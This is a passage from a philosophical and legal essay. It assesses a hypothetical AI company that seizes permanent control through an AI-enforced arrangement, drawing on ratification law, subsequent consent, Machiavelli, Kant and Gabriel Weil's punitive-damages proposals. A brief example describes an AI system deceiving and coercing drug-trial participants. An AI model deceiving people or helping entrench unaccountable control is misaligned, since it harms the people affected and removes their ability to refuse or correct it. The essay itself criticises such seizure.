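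In 1982, some of Kennedy's former advisers gave a different account from Acheson's. In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, they called the outcome "fundamentally the achievement of two men", Kennedy and Khrushchev. In retrospect, they thought both leaders would have done everything possible to prevent escalation, but they admitted that nobody near the top of either government could have been certain of that about the other side. The two leaders also did not fully control their own forces. Katzenstein says base commanders and submarine captains were crucial in stopping escalations that could have been catastrophic.

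Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, examines why people fail to learn from such crises and become overconfident that leaders can control nuclear weapons. He argues that this overconfidence is itself dangerous, and he finds that some of its sources are particularly acute in France, whose experience of the crisis he studied using unpublished records. If the company mistook luck for control in the same way, its leaders might run the arrangement with more confidence than their success justified.

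Experts can make this mistake too. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about the past. Those who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked settled explanations were more likely to deny that events they had already explained had nearly turned out differently. An expert who believes that careful companies succeed may likewise dismiss evidence that this one almost failed.

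### When the result is in

The crisis seemed over when Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, but the two governments argued for weeks more about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. The verdict on Kennedy took much longer to change. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) describes how historians first credited brilliant crisis management but over six decades came to see a dangerous draw, reached through miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck. Other verdicts have collapsed much faster. Crowds cheered Chamberlain when he returned from Munich in September 1938, but by the following March Hitler had occupied Prague.

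In the worked case, the value of 100 describes how things go in the long run, so nobody could observe it on any particular date. People living ten years after the gamble would know only how the first ten years had gone. Katzenstein makes a similar point about the eighty years in which no country has used nuclear weapons in a conflict, which is a long time in human terms but almost nothing on a geological scale. He cites forecaster Nate Silver's assumption that the chance of a large nuclear war is about 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one would be 76% over eighty years and only about 50% over 200.

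People would learn just as little about the company's arrangement from a quiet start. Someone might begin by thinking it equally likely that the arrangement is sound or that it has a hidden flaw with a 1 in 200 chance of causing its collapse each year. After ten years without trouble, she should be only 51% confident that it is sound, so anyone who declares success then is relying mostly on what they already believed. Her confidence should rise to 62% after a century without trouble and 73% after two.

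Waiting longer for a verdict creates another problem, because the result depends increasingly on other people. If the arrangement is flourishing after 200 years, the credit may belong to officials who repaired its faults long after the founder died. Later judges may also have learned their standards from the arrangement itself. No date is obviously right, but whoever chooses one should do so before seeing how things are going, and should treat bad news on that date the same way as good news.

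### Consequences nobody can trace

Even a very late verdict would leave out most of what the company's choice caused. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is true of nearly everything people do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), his premises are that many actions affect which people come to exist, and that those people's actions have further effects without end. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total, and Lenman concludes that consequences give people no real guidance.

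In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road, delaying other people by a few seconds. One of them conceives a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which child is conceived. That child's whole life then follows from the decision to stop. Such effects do not fade over time, and they don't reliably cancel out. If an action has 100 independent effects of one point each, equally likely to be good or bad, the total will on average be about eight points away from zero. With 10,000 such effects, it will be about 80 points away. Effects that nobody can predict could easily be larger than the differences in the company's table.

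Greaves accepts that people can never be much more than 50% confident about which of two actions will turn out better, but she argues that they can still judge which has the higher expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past her, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities therefore affect both expected values equally and make no difference to the comparison.

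Lenman objects that this relies on a rule that gives equal probabilities to possibilities the evidence does not distinguish, and that the rule can give contradictory answers. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each. But if you list ten possible colours, the same rule gives red a tenth. Greaves admits that the unrestricted rule has this problem, but thinks reasoning of this kind is much safer than Lenman supposes. Dorsey (2012) replies, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds.

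These replies work when the unknown effects are evenly balanced. Greaves thinks cluelessness is more serious when people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects and cannot tell how to weigh them. The worked case is of this kind, because a permanent arrangement might prevent wars for thousands of years but might also preserve a moral mistake for just as long. Those possibilities are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

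The table left out the long-run effect of permanence. If reasonable people put that effect anywhere between a loss of 30 points and a gain of 30, including it changes the company's eight-point advantage on the day to anything from a 22-point loss to a 38-point gain. Neither the company nor its critics could claim that the long-run effect supported their position. But the critics had asked the company to leave the question open while people learned more, and it acted irreversibly instead.

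Alan Hájek raises a deeper doubt about whether there is any fact about how an untaken option would have gone. In an example from *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024), you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Hájek thinks it is false that, if you had gone to the pub, the next coin somebody tossed would have landed heads. He thinks it is also false that it would have landed tails, because either might have happened. Other philosophers call such claims indeterminate rather than false, but agree that they are not true. A history of the world without the company's gamble would depend on a vast number of events like that coin toss.

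If Hájek is right, "waiting would have produced an excellent agreement" may not be true at all, even as a fact nobody can discover. The company also cannot state as fact that history would have gone worse without it. The calculations still hold, because they compare the result with the chances of what might have happened. Hájek considers defending judgments about consequences in this way, using either objective chances or probabilities based on evidence. He also considers looking only at short-term consequences, described in fairly general terms.

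He also shows why the chances matter, using the example of a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. Connecting the device would obviously be wrong, but it is hard to explain why with a theory based only on what *would* happen. It isn't true that billions of people would die if the psychopath connected it, because the coin might land tails.

### What people can still judge

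Some conclusions hold however much the causes of disaster overlap. If the company's odds were right, its advantage over the average result of waiting was between 10 points, if the two disasters always occur together, and 32.5 points, if they never do. The chance that waiting would have turned out better was between 19% and 25%. The company can therefore say that its result was probably better than what waiting would have brought, but not that it probably saved the world, because the chance that waiting would have ended in disaster was at most one in four.

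People can judge some things about the arrangement without comparing it to anything, such as whether everyone has enough to eat, whether critics can speak safely, and whether those in control obey their own rules. If it fails on these, the claim that a rival would have been worse is a weak defense.

They can also judge how the company dealt with its ignorance. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first twenty-four hours. He used the time to consider other options, and George explains that Kennedy preferred the blockade partly because it let him postpone the risk of a major war and respond as things changed. The company's records would show whether it searched as hard as Kennedy did for a reversible alternative, investigated its rivals instead of assuming the worst about them, or made a serious attempt to negotiate.

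The company should have to show that waiting would have been worse, rather than leaving its critics to prove that it would have been better. Similarly, when someone destroys a document that a court needs, the judge may let the jury assume that it would have hurt that person's case. The comparison is imperfect, because there was no record of what waiting would have brought for the company to destroy, and if it had waited, nobody would have known how acting alone would have gone. The company should still bear the burden because waiting would have left people able to try other things later, possibly including the company's plan, and it removed that possibility without asking anyone.

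## Whether later approval can supply the missing mandate

The company in the worked case asked nobody before it acted. Suppose it holds a vote ten years later, and nine in ten people approve of the arrangement. Its supporters might say this makes up for the missing mandate, because people have now agreed to what the company did. Ratification is approval that comes after an unauthorised act and treats it as if it had been authorised. Courts have long dealt with ratification, mostly in contract cases, and they accept it only under certain conditions.

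### How ratification works in law

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Lawyers, brokers and company officers are all agents. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that if a principal ratifies, or later approves, an unauthorised deal, the deal binds the principal as if the agent had had authority from the start. This rule is useful because many agents who exceed their authority do so by mistake, and the principal may still want the deal.

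After the horse its treasurer had backed won, the village hall's committee could disown the bet and demand its money back, or adopt the bet and keep the winnings. If it adopted the bet, it would ordinarily give up its claims against the treasurer for placing it.

Ratification requires the principal to know all the important facts, have the legal capacity to decide, and approve of their own free will. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve". The approval must also be specific. In a case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for cheated clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court would not accept the argument without examining the facts further, because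 the client had signed nothing stating that taking the fund's money meant approving the settlement.

Courts sometimes infer approval when a principal learns what happened and keeps the benefits. But keeping the benefits is little evidence of approval if the principal could not have undone the deal. Justice Henshaw's opinion in *Pac. Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1907) concerns a company president, Sidney Smith, whose directors had allowed him to give one customer about $15,000 of credit. When the customer failed, its outstanding notes came to $60,000. The company recovered what it could from the bankrupt customer, and Smith's estate argued that by doing so the company had ratified the loans and released him.

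The California Supreme Court disagreed. The sales were binding whether or not the directors liked them, so collecting part of the debt did not show that they approved. Henshaw compares an agent who has orders to sell wheat for at least a dollar a bushel and sells it for fifty cents. The owner cannot cancel the sale, but can take the fifty cents and still hold the agent liable for the rest. Keeping the proceeds releases the agent from liability only if the owner knew all the facts, could have cancelled the sale and chose not to.

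### Madison's convention

In February 1787 the American Congress recommended a convention for the "sole and express purpose of revising the articles of confederation", the agreement that then joined the states. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Their instructions called for Congress and the states to confirm any changes, but the delegates proposed that the new constitution take effect once the people of nine of the thirteen states had approved it.

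In *The Federalist 40* (1788), James Madison defended the Constitutional Convention against the charge that it had exceeded its powers. He argued first that if the delegates could not both keep the Articles of Confederation and create an adequate government, they were right to put the end before the means. That argument is too convenient, since almost any agent who ignores instructions can claim to have served the purpose behind them.

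Madison's better argument was that the convention had only given advice. Its plan was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" unless the people approved it, and their approval would blot out all "antecedent errors and irregularities". He also thought that someone has to make the first proposal without authority, because a whole people cannot spontaneously act together.

People could refuse to ratify the US Constitution, and their state would then stay out of the new union, as North Carolina did until 1789 and Rhode Island until 1790. But hardly any women voted on it, and no enslaved people did, so the vote could not supply their permission.

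An AI company could follow Madison's example by publishing a proposed arrangement and waiting for an answer, but the company in the worked case put its arrangement into effect first.

### Jefferson's guardian

The Louisiana Purchase is closer to the worked case because the government acted before the public could approve. In 1803 two American diplomats, sent to buy New Orleans and perhaps Florida, agreed without authority to buy the whole of Louisiana from France for $15 million. The purchase roughly doubled the size of the United States. President Thomas Jefferson was pleased, but he believed the Constitution did not allow the government to acquire foreign territory.

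In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John Breckinridge*, Jefferson says Congress should approve the treaty, pay for it, and then ask the nation for a constitutional amendment confirming what it had done. He compares the government to a guardian who spends a ward's money on valuable neighbouring land. When the ward comes of age, the guardian says, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". If the ward disavows him, the guardian has to get out of the difficulty as best he can.

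In this comparison, the guardian bears the loss if the ward refuses, so the ward has a real choice. The American public never got that choice. The Senate approved the treaty in October 1803, and no constitutional amendment followed. Voters re-elected Jefferson by a wide margin the next year, which suggests most of them did not object, but people vote for a president for many reasons.

Even an amendment would have expressed only the approval of American citizens, who could ratify what the government had done in their name but could not give permission on behalf of the people whose land it was. Roughly 50,000 settlers and Black people, free and enslaved, lived in Louisiana, along with perhaps as many Native Americans. In his letter, Jefferson does not suggest asking any of them. He proposes giving land there to Native Americans from east of the Mississippi in exchange for their own land.

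Jefferson also writes that the government did for the people what "they would have done for themselves" if they could. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch defends some appeals to what people would have agreed to by distinguishing nonalienation, which is roughly living in line with one's deepest commitments, from sovereignty, which is having the final say. If everyone would have agreed to the company's arrangement, that is some assurance that it respects what they care about, but they still did not have the final say.

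### Checking the company's vote

The company could meet some of the conditions for ratification. It could open its records so that voters knew how its staff reached the 80% estimate, which safety tests had gone badly, and what the negotiators had nearly agreed. If it hid any of this, the vote would not meet the first condition, however large the majority.

The company would also have to show that it had acted on behalf of the people voting. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about an unauthorised advertising text message, where a court held that companies could not ratify the act of a sender who was not their agent. Similarly, the rest of humanity could not ratify a company's seizure of control for its shareholders' benefit. A company that claimed to act for everyone might pass this test.

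Age also affects who can ratify. DeMott explains that in American law a principal must have existed when the agent acted, but needs legal capacity only when ratifying. English law requires capacity at both times. A girl who was eight when the company acted could therefore ratify as an adult under the American rule, but not under the English one. Her brother, born a year after the gamble, could not ratify under either. If the vote took place sixty years after the gamble and the world had the same mix of ages as today, only about one person in seven would have been alive when the company acted.

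A company faces a similar problem with contracts its founders signed before it existed. In American law, the company cannot ratify such a contract, but it can adopt it from then on. People born after the gamble could likewise accept the arrangement as their own without implying that anybody had authorised it.

The vote cannot supply the missing mandate, most clearly because people have no power to refuse. If nine in ten voted no, the arrangement would still be permanent. People who take its medicines, pay its taxes and vote in its elections are making the best of something they cannot undo, like the owner of the wheat, who takes the fifty cents because the sale has already happened. DeMott notes that in the United States, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not release the agent from liability.

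The company might be able to hold a real vote on part of the arrangement. Suppose a no vote would replace the company's leaders with an elected council but leave the AI system in place. A yes vote could then ratify the leaders' continued control, because people could have ended it. It could not ratify the choice to build a permanent system, because the system would remain whatever the result.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because principals can wait to see how a deal turns out before deciding whether to accept it. Waiting usually protects the principal, but after a disaster there might be nobody left to vote, so the company would face the voters only if it had succeeded.

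By then, they would no longer be voting on a gamble. A cautious woman might think the company had a 75% chance of success. If she weighs gains by their square roots, as the cautious judge did earlier, she would have refused the gamble beforehand because she would have wanted at least a 76% chance. After the success, she can sincerely vote for a result worth 100 and still object to the gamble, without changing her mind about the odds or how much risk is acceptable.

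### When people are grateful afterwards

Philosophers have argued about later approval mainly in connection with paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see that they were wise. Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed this into a theory that bases the justification for such interference on actual consent.

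Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions. The person may consent beforehand or afterwards. It is also enough if they are disposed to consent afterwards, either when asked or when they learn a relevant fact. This last condition would be convenient for the company, because its leaders could say that any remaining critics would approve if they were better informed.

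Van De Veer later gave an example in which a gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that then explodes. You may well be grateful without thinking the gang had any right to hit you. In a 1994 article on whether gratitude makes paternalism okay, Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens if the person becomes grateful, then regretful, and then changes their mind again. If each change altered the moral verdict, the company's gamble could be justified in a prosperous decade and unjustified in the next.

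Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that critics have confused consent with gratitude. He holds that people consent to something when they do not mind it, meaning that they give up any claim to compensation. He imagines a prankster who throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into the bag. You can be glad to be rid of the scorpion and still demand money for your ruined belongings. Similarly, people may be glad of the company's arrangement and still hold its leaders to account for imposing it.

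Chwang mainly argues that the objections to later consent apply equally to earlier consent. People also change their minds before an operation, and surgeons still rely on what they agreed to. Critics say later consent depends on chance, since the person might be struck by lightning before giving it. Chwang answers that chance can also interfere with earlier consent, for example if someone forges the patient's agreement. If we judge by what the surgeon could reasonably expect, neither event makes the surgeon's choice wrong.

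This reply is effective, but the company could not have expected everyone's consent. A person who stops a stranger from walking onto an unsafe bridge has no time to ask and can be almost certain that the stranger will not mind. The company had time to ask, and it took a 20% risk that nobody would be left to consent. In the earlier example, one person in ten would also dislike the company's arrangement, so it had little reason to expect consent from those 800 million people even if it succeeded.

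Chwang also accepts that refusal may sometimes count for more than consent given at another time. He uses this to explain why a man may not force sex on a woman even if he expects her not to mind afterwards. Permanent control over people's future seems important enough to justify a similar rule, and it would be odd if the company could avoid that rule by never giving anyone a chance to refuse.

Later attitudes matter more for judging what someone may do next than for judging what they have already done. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns the people who kept him off an unsafe bridge. His complaint does not make their interference wrong if they did not know then that he would object, but it does make it wrong to interfere with him again.

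### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad of it later. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in a 2009 paper that this reasoning can fail even when the prediction is true and the gladness is reasonable. One of her examples, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the source of the case about a young mother mentioned earlier in connection with Gauguin.

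A fourteen-year-old girl can have a child now and give it a poor start in life, or wait several years and have a different child, who would get a better one. She might reason that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it, so she should have it now. Her prediction is probably correct, because once the child exists it would be strange for her to wish she had waited and had a different one, but she still ought to wait.

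Harman attributes the mother's later preference to her love for a particular person. That love makes it reasonable for her to prefer the life she has, but it was not a reason to choose that life before the child existed. If she waited, she would love the later child too and be just as glad she had waited. Since she can expect to be glad either way, she cannot use that expectation to decide whether to wait.

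The reasoning does work in other cases. Someone who dreads the dentist may rightly think, "I'll be glad I went", because the healthy teeth that will make her glad are already a reason to go. People who were alive when the company acted may be glad of the arrangement for the same kind of reason. If it cured a man's heart disease, that benefit counted in favour of acting at the time, although a negotiated agreement might have cured him too.

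People born later are more like the young mother's child. A permanent change in who controls the world's most powerful technology would affect where people live and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed if the company had waited. Suppose 95% of them are glad to be alive. They would be about as glad if the arrangement were worth 60 instead of 100, and a different population might have been equally glad under a negotiated agreement. Their gladness therefore would not show whether the company had been right to prefer its arrangement.

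Parfit used the case to raise what he called the non-identity problem. If the girl's child has a life worth living, he cannot complain that she made him worse off by not waiting, because he would not have existed if she had waited. The company might use this point against critics who were born under the arrangement. But the same point prevents the company from claiming to have made those people better off, because without the gamble they would not have existed to be worse off.

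### Owing one's existence to a wrong

R. Jay Wallace's work on regret suggests that people born after the gamble may be unable to wish it had never happened. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* describes his idea of all-in regret, which means wishing that something had gone differently even after taking into account everything that followed. Its opposite is affirmation, which means preferring on balance that things happened as they did. If someone affirms her life and knows that it depended on the gamble, it seems she must affirm the gamble too.

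Wallace thinks many people are already in a similar position. Comfortable people in rich countries owe some of their advantages to slavery and colonialism, so it is hard for them to affirm their lives without affirming those injustices. He calls this the bourgeois predicament. The philosopher Robert Adams points out that he would not exist without the First World War, because it led to his parents' meeting. He is glad to be alive, but this gives him no reason to think that the governments of 1914 decided well.

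Monika Betzler replied to Wallace that people can value their own lives and attachments while regretting what caused them. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* finds this reply somewhat unsatisfying. Someone who shifts between valuing his life and regretting its causes may resemble a Victorian mill-owner who enjoys his wealth while ignoring the workers who produced it. In the essay's gentler example, a man is happily married to his second wife but would not be married to her had his first wife lived. He may be unable to say which history he prefers overall, and refusing to think about it can seem evasive.

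We can judge the company without settling this dispute. If Betzler is right, a woman born under the arrangement can be glad of her life and regret the gamble that led to it. If Wallace is right, she cannot regret it all things considered, but this is because she is attached to her own life, and her attachment is not evidence about the company's reasons. She can still say that the company should have asked, just as Adams can condemn the people who started the war. An arrangement may also shape the values by which people judge it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) observes that consent seems less than fully effective when it rests on preferences that a poor information environment has produced.

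### What free and lasting approval is worth

Suppose, though, that the approval is as good as it could be. The people who approve were adults on the day of the gamble and faced the risk themselves. They have read the company's records, including the embarrassing parts. They can criticise the arrangement safely, a no vote would remove its leaders, and large majorities say yes in every vote for thirty years. Such approval would be hard to dismiss as relief or habit.

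Approval from people who can refuse safely and effectively is much better evidence of endorsement than a yes from people who have no real choice. Suppose we think a particular voter is as likely to endorse the arrangement as not, and that people who endorse it vote yes 95% of the time. If refusing is pointless and slightly dangerous, people who don't endorse it might still vote yes 80% of the time. A yes then raises the chance that she endorses it from 50% to only 54%. If refusing is safe and effective, and only 10% of those who don't endorse it vote yes, the chance rises to 90%.

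Approval can also change what the company owes. A person who was wronged can usually choose to drop the matter, and informed adults who say they no longer mind have given up their own claims. Anyone who insists they must keep resenting the company is also making a decision for them. I think this is the best argument for taking hindsight approval seriously, because it relies on the same respect for people's choices that made the gamble objectionable.

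People can give up only their own claims. If nine in ten people later waive their claims against the company, the remaining tenth still keep theirs. Approval that comes thirty years later also cannot have been one of the company's reasons for acting, although a well-founded expectation of it could have been. The leaders could have asked people beforehand whether they were willing to take the risk, but chose not to.

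Anna Mohr's surgeon operated on an ear she had not agreed to let him touch. If she had thanked him instead of suing, he would have owed her nothing, but his hospital would still have had good reason to make sure that he asked the next patient for consent first.

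## Keeping the arrangement, and rewarding or punishing those who imposed it

Anna Mohr could keep any benefit from the surgeon's operation on her ear and still sue him. People living under the company's arrangement also have to decide both whether to keep cooperating with it and how to treat the leaders who imposed it. A good result matters a great deal to the first decision but less to the second, because the leaders are as much to blame as they would have been after a disaster, and their treatment affects what others considering similar gambles expect.

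### Machiavelli on Romulus

In legend, Romulus killed his brother Remus when he founded Rome, and later agreed to the killing of Titus Tatius, who shared the throne with him. Niccolò Machiavelli defends Romulus in the *Discourses on Livy* (1531), writing that the result excuses him even though the deed accuses him. Machiavelli thinks one person usually has to found or reform a state, because a group would disagree about what to do. He also thinks people should condemn those who use violence to destroy, rather than those who use it to repair.

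Machiavelli attaches conditions to this argument, which otherwise seems to suit the company. The founder must act for the common good, not for himself or his heirs. He must not leave the power he seized to a successor, who might use it for ambition even if the founder had used it well. Machiavelli also thinks a state lasts longer when many people look after it. He thinks Romulus had good motives because Romulus set up a senate at once and kept only the command of the army in war and the right to summon the senators.

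By this test, a result worth 100 doesn't excuse the company's leaders unless they also give away most of their control. Passing it to successors they choose is what Machiavelli warned against. They have a claim to his excuse if they pass it to an assembly that can overrule them, though the people they shut out might still not accept that excuse.

### Kant on successful revolutions

Machiavelli excuses the founder of a city if the city succeeds. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant does not let a revolution's success excuse the rebels. He denies that subjects ever have a right to rebel, because people need a common authority to settle their disputes by law, and a rebel who overthrows it becomes the judge in his own case. But once a revolution has succeeded, he says, people must obey the new government as good citizens, even though it began unlawfully, because they still need a common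 authority. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he also says that if an illegal revolution produces a better constitution, nobody may force the people back under the old one, although the rebels could rightly have been punished while the revolution was going on.

Chile came close to keeping an arrangement while punishing the man who imposed it. General Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973, and the constitution his government introduced in 1980 stayed in force, much amended, after he left the presidency in 1990. British police arrested him in 1998, and Chilean judges later charged him over killings and kidnappings under his rule. He died in 2006 before any court had convicted him. In 2022 and 2023 Chileans voted down two proposed replacements for the constitution, some because they liked the old text and others because they disliked the new drafts. Those votes kept the constitution in place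 but did not clear Pinochet of the charges.

Whether to keep an arrangement depends on how it compares with the options people still have. Suppose mass refusal to cooperate would lower the value of the company's arrangement from 100 to 60 without restoring the lost choice. People would then have good reason to cooperate. They would also have reason to cooperate with an arrangement worth only 65, even though waiting would have been worth 72 on average, because they can no longer wait. Their cooperation is therefore very weak evidence about whether the gamble was right.

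Kant's view is harder to defend when the arrangement is permanent. He expected rulers to reform bad constitutions gradually, and he limited obedience to what does not conflict with morality. If nobody can reform the arrangement, only obedience remains. But in "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant considers a church assembly that binds its members and their successors to a fixed creed for ever. He argues that no age may prevent the next from correcting its errors. He calls the assembly's act "a crime against human nature" and says that later generations may reject the creed, even if parliaments and peace treaties have confirmed it.

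Together, these texts suggest that people should obey the arrangement's ordinary laws without accepting its claim to be permanent. That may make little difference while an AI enforces the arrangement. But if a later controller offered to share power, or engineers found a safe way to loosen the system, nobody would owe it to the founder to refuse.

Courts can also uphold some acts of an unlawful government and reject others, depending on their purpose. In *Texas v. White* (1869), after the American Civil War, the Supreme Court said that courts should generally uphold what Texas's secessionist government had done to keep ordinary life in order, such as protecting marriages and property sales, but not what it had done to support the rebellion. Independent courts under the company's arrangement could similarly uphold people's contracts and pensions and ignore a rule that gave the leaders immunity.

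### Penalties nobody can collect

A penalty can influence the company's choice only if its leaders expect somebody to impose it. Suppose the law punishes people who ruin the world but not those whose gambles succeed. The leaders have a 20% chance of ruining the world, but if they do, there may be no judge left to sentence them, and they may not survive either. They can therefore expect to escape the penalty, however severe it is.

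Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls harms like this "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A harm can be non-compensable even if it falls well short of extinction. He says that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, and that an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible long before it had paid the victims' families.

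*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls an injurer judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full. For example, a company with $50 billion that takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected loss of $10 billion, but its own expected loss is only $500 million because it can lose no more than it owns. This problem occurs in environmental law, and compulsory insurance can reduce it. In a 2019 study, the economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage, about 6% of them left the market immediately, many with poor records, and groundwater contamination fell.

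Even without a law, the leaders have some reason to be careful, because a disaster would probably kill them too. But Weil points out that people worry less about a risk to themselves than they should about a risk to eight billion others. And leaders who go ahead at 20% have already accepted the danger to themselves.

A law could instead forbid the gamble regardless of its outcome. But if the gamble succeeded, the winners would control the world's most powerful technology, and perhaps the courts as well. The public might also prefer to pardon them, out of gratitude and because no rivals would be left to deter once control of advanced AI was permanently settled. A company that foresees a pardon has little reason to fear the law, so a penalty would have to be imposed before the final step to deter it.

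### Weil's charge for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay heavily for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which cover the harm a plaintiff suffered, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil would use punitive damages to charge companies for disasters they risked but did not cause.

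Suppose that releasing a flawed AI system creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident with $10 million of harm, after which the victims can sue. Since the company will face a lawsuit only one time in ten, the court must award $10 billion in punitive damages to make the company's expected payment match the $1 billion expected loss.

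Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. CP is the harm the plaintiff suffered, and CT is the total expected harm that a court could make the company pay for. In the example, N is $1 billion, CP is $10 million and CT is $1 million (a tenth of $10 million), so S is $10 billion if the last factor is 1.

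That factor measures how much preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also prevent the catastrophe, compared with the average for all payable injuries. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. Without this adjustment, a company might spend money on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

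Weil's own example leaves out the chance of the accident that leads to the lawsuit. An AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages. But if the harm to participants had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the company would have expected beforehand to pay $200 million, a tenth of the loss it risked. Weil says companies should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, which in this case would require an award ten times larger.

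He wants juries to use the risk that a reasonable person with the company's information would have estimated at the time, the evidence-relative standard. In the AXRP interview he accepts that juries will make mistakes, but thinks these will do little harm as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. The experiments on hindsight make it doubtful that juries would meet this condition, because jurors who know an accident happened would probably overestimate the risk and award too much.

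Such an award also faces legal obstacles. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the $10 billion award is 1,000 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and to count harm that was only risked, but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

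The scheme also needs plenty of small accidents. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, with 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but with only ten, the limit falls to ten times. The $1 trillion example has 100 accidents for every catastrophe, so each accident needs a $10 billion award, which is about as much as insurers now cover. If there were only ten accidents for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion.

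Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities are. A company that could not persuade an insurer, or its own investors, to cover the risk could not deploy its system. But very large punitive awards make insurance harder to get. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that scholars disagree about whether to limit punitive damages so that insurers will cover AI catastrophes, or to expand them as Weil wants. It suggests that AI companies could cover one another through a mutual insurer, which would also give each company a reason to monitor the others.

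None of this would deter the company in the worked case. If disaster means that everyone dies, and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure American regulators use, a 20% chance of disaster is an expected loss of $16 quadrillion, more than the world produces in a century. The company would also argue that it added no risk, since waiting was just as dangerous. And if the plan worked at the first attempt without injuring anyone, nobody could bring the kind of lawsuit Weil's scheme depends on.

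### Paying the winners

Rewards for success can encourage bad gambles in a similar way. In 2022, some charitable funders were experimenting with impact markets, in which investors pay for a project in advance and can later sell their share of the credit to a funder who likes the results. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt object in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) that a project that does terrible harm is worth nothing on such a market, the same as a project that achieves nothing.

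Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm. On average it does $800,000 of net harm. But if a funder will pay $1 million for the credit after a success, the right to that credit is worth about $100,000 beforehand. Investors could make money from the project even though everyone agrees that it should not go ahead.

A founder can face the same incentive even where there is no market. If the company's chance of success were only 40%, acting would be worth 40 and waiting would be worth 72. A founder who expected power and a place in history after a success, and no personal penalty after a failure, might still prefer to act.

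The obvious remedy is for funders to pay a successful project no more than it was worth on the evidence available beforehand. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would keep to this, because "buy what you like" is an easier rule to follow. Careful funders also cannot undo the influence of careless ones, since the price depends on the most that anyone will pay. Funders who know a project succeeded will also tend to overestimate how promising it looked at the start.

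The Impact Markets team replied that prize contests have long had the same weakness without routinely causing catastrophes, and that it could remove risky projects or close its marketplace. Others in the discussion suggested that projects should put up money in advance and lose it if they did harm. These answers are reasonable for small projects, but nobody could put up enough money to cover the company's gamble, or close it down after it had succeeded.

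Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also argue that the people who set up impact markets should never receive such rewards for doing so, because the prospect of a large payment would distort their judgment. For the same reason, the company's leaders and their appointees should have no part in deciding what the leaders have earned.

### Why courts count results

Courts often punish people more when harm follows. In England and Wales, dangerous driving carries at most two years in prison, but causing death by dangerous driving can carry a life sentence. If luck doesn't affect how much blame people deserve, this difference needs some other defence.

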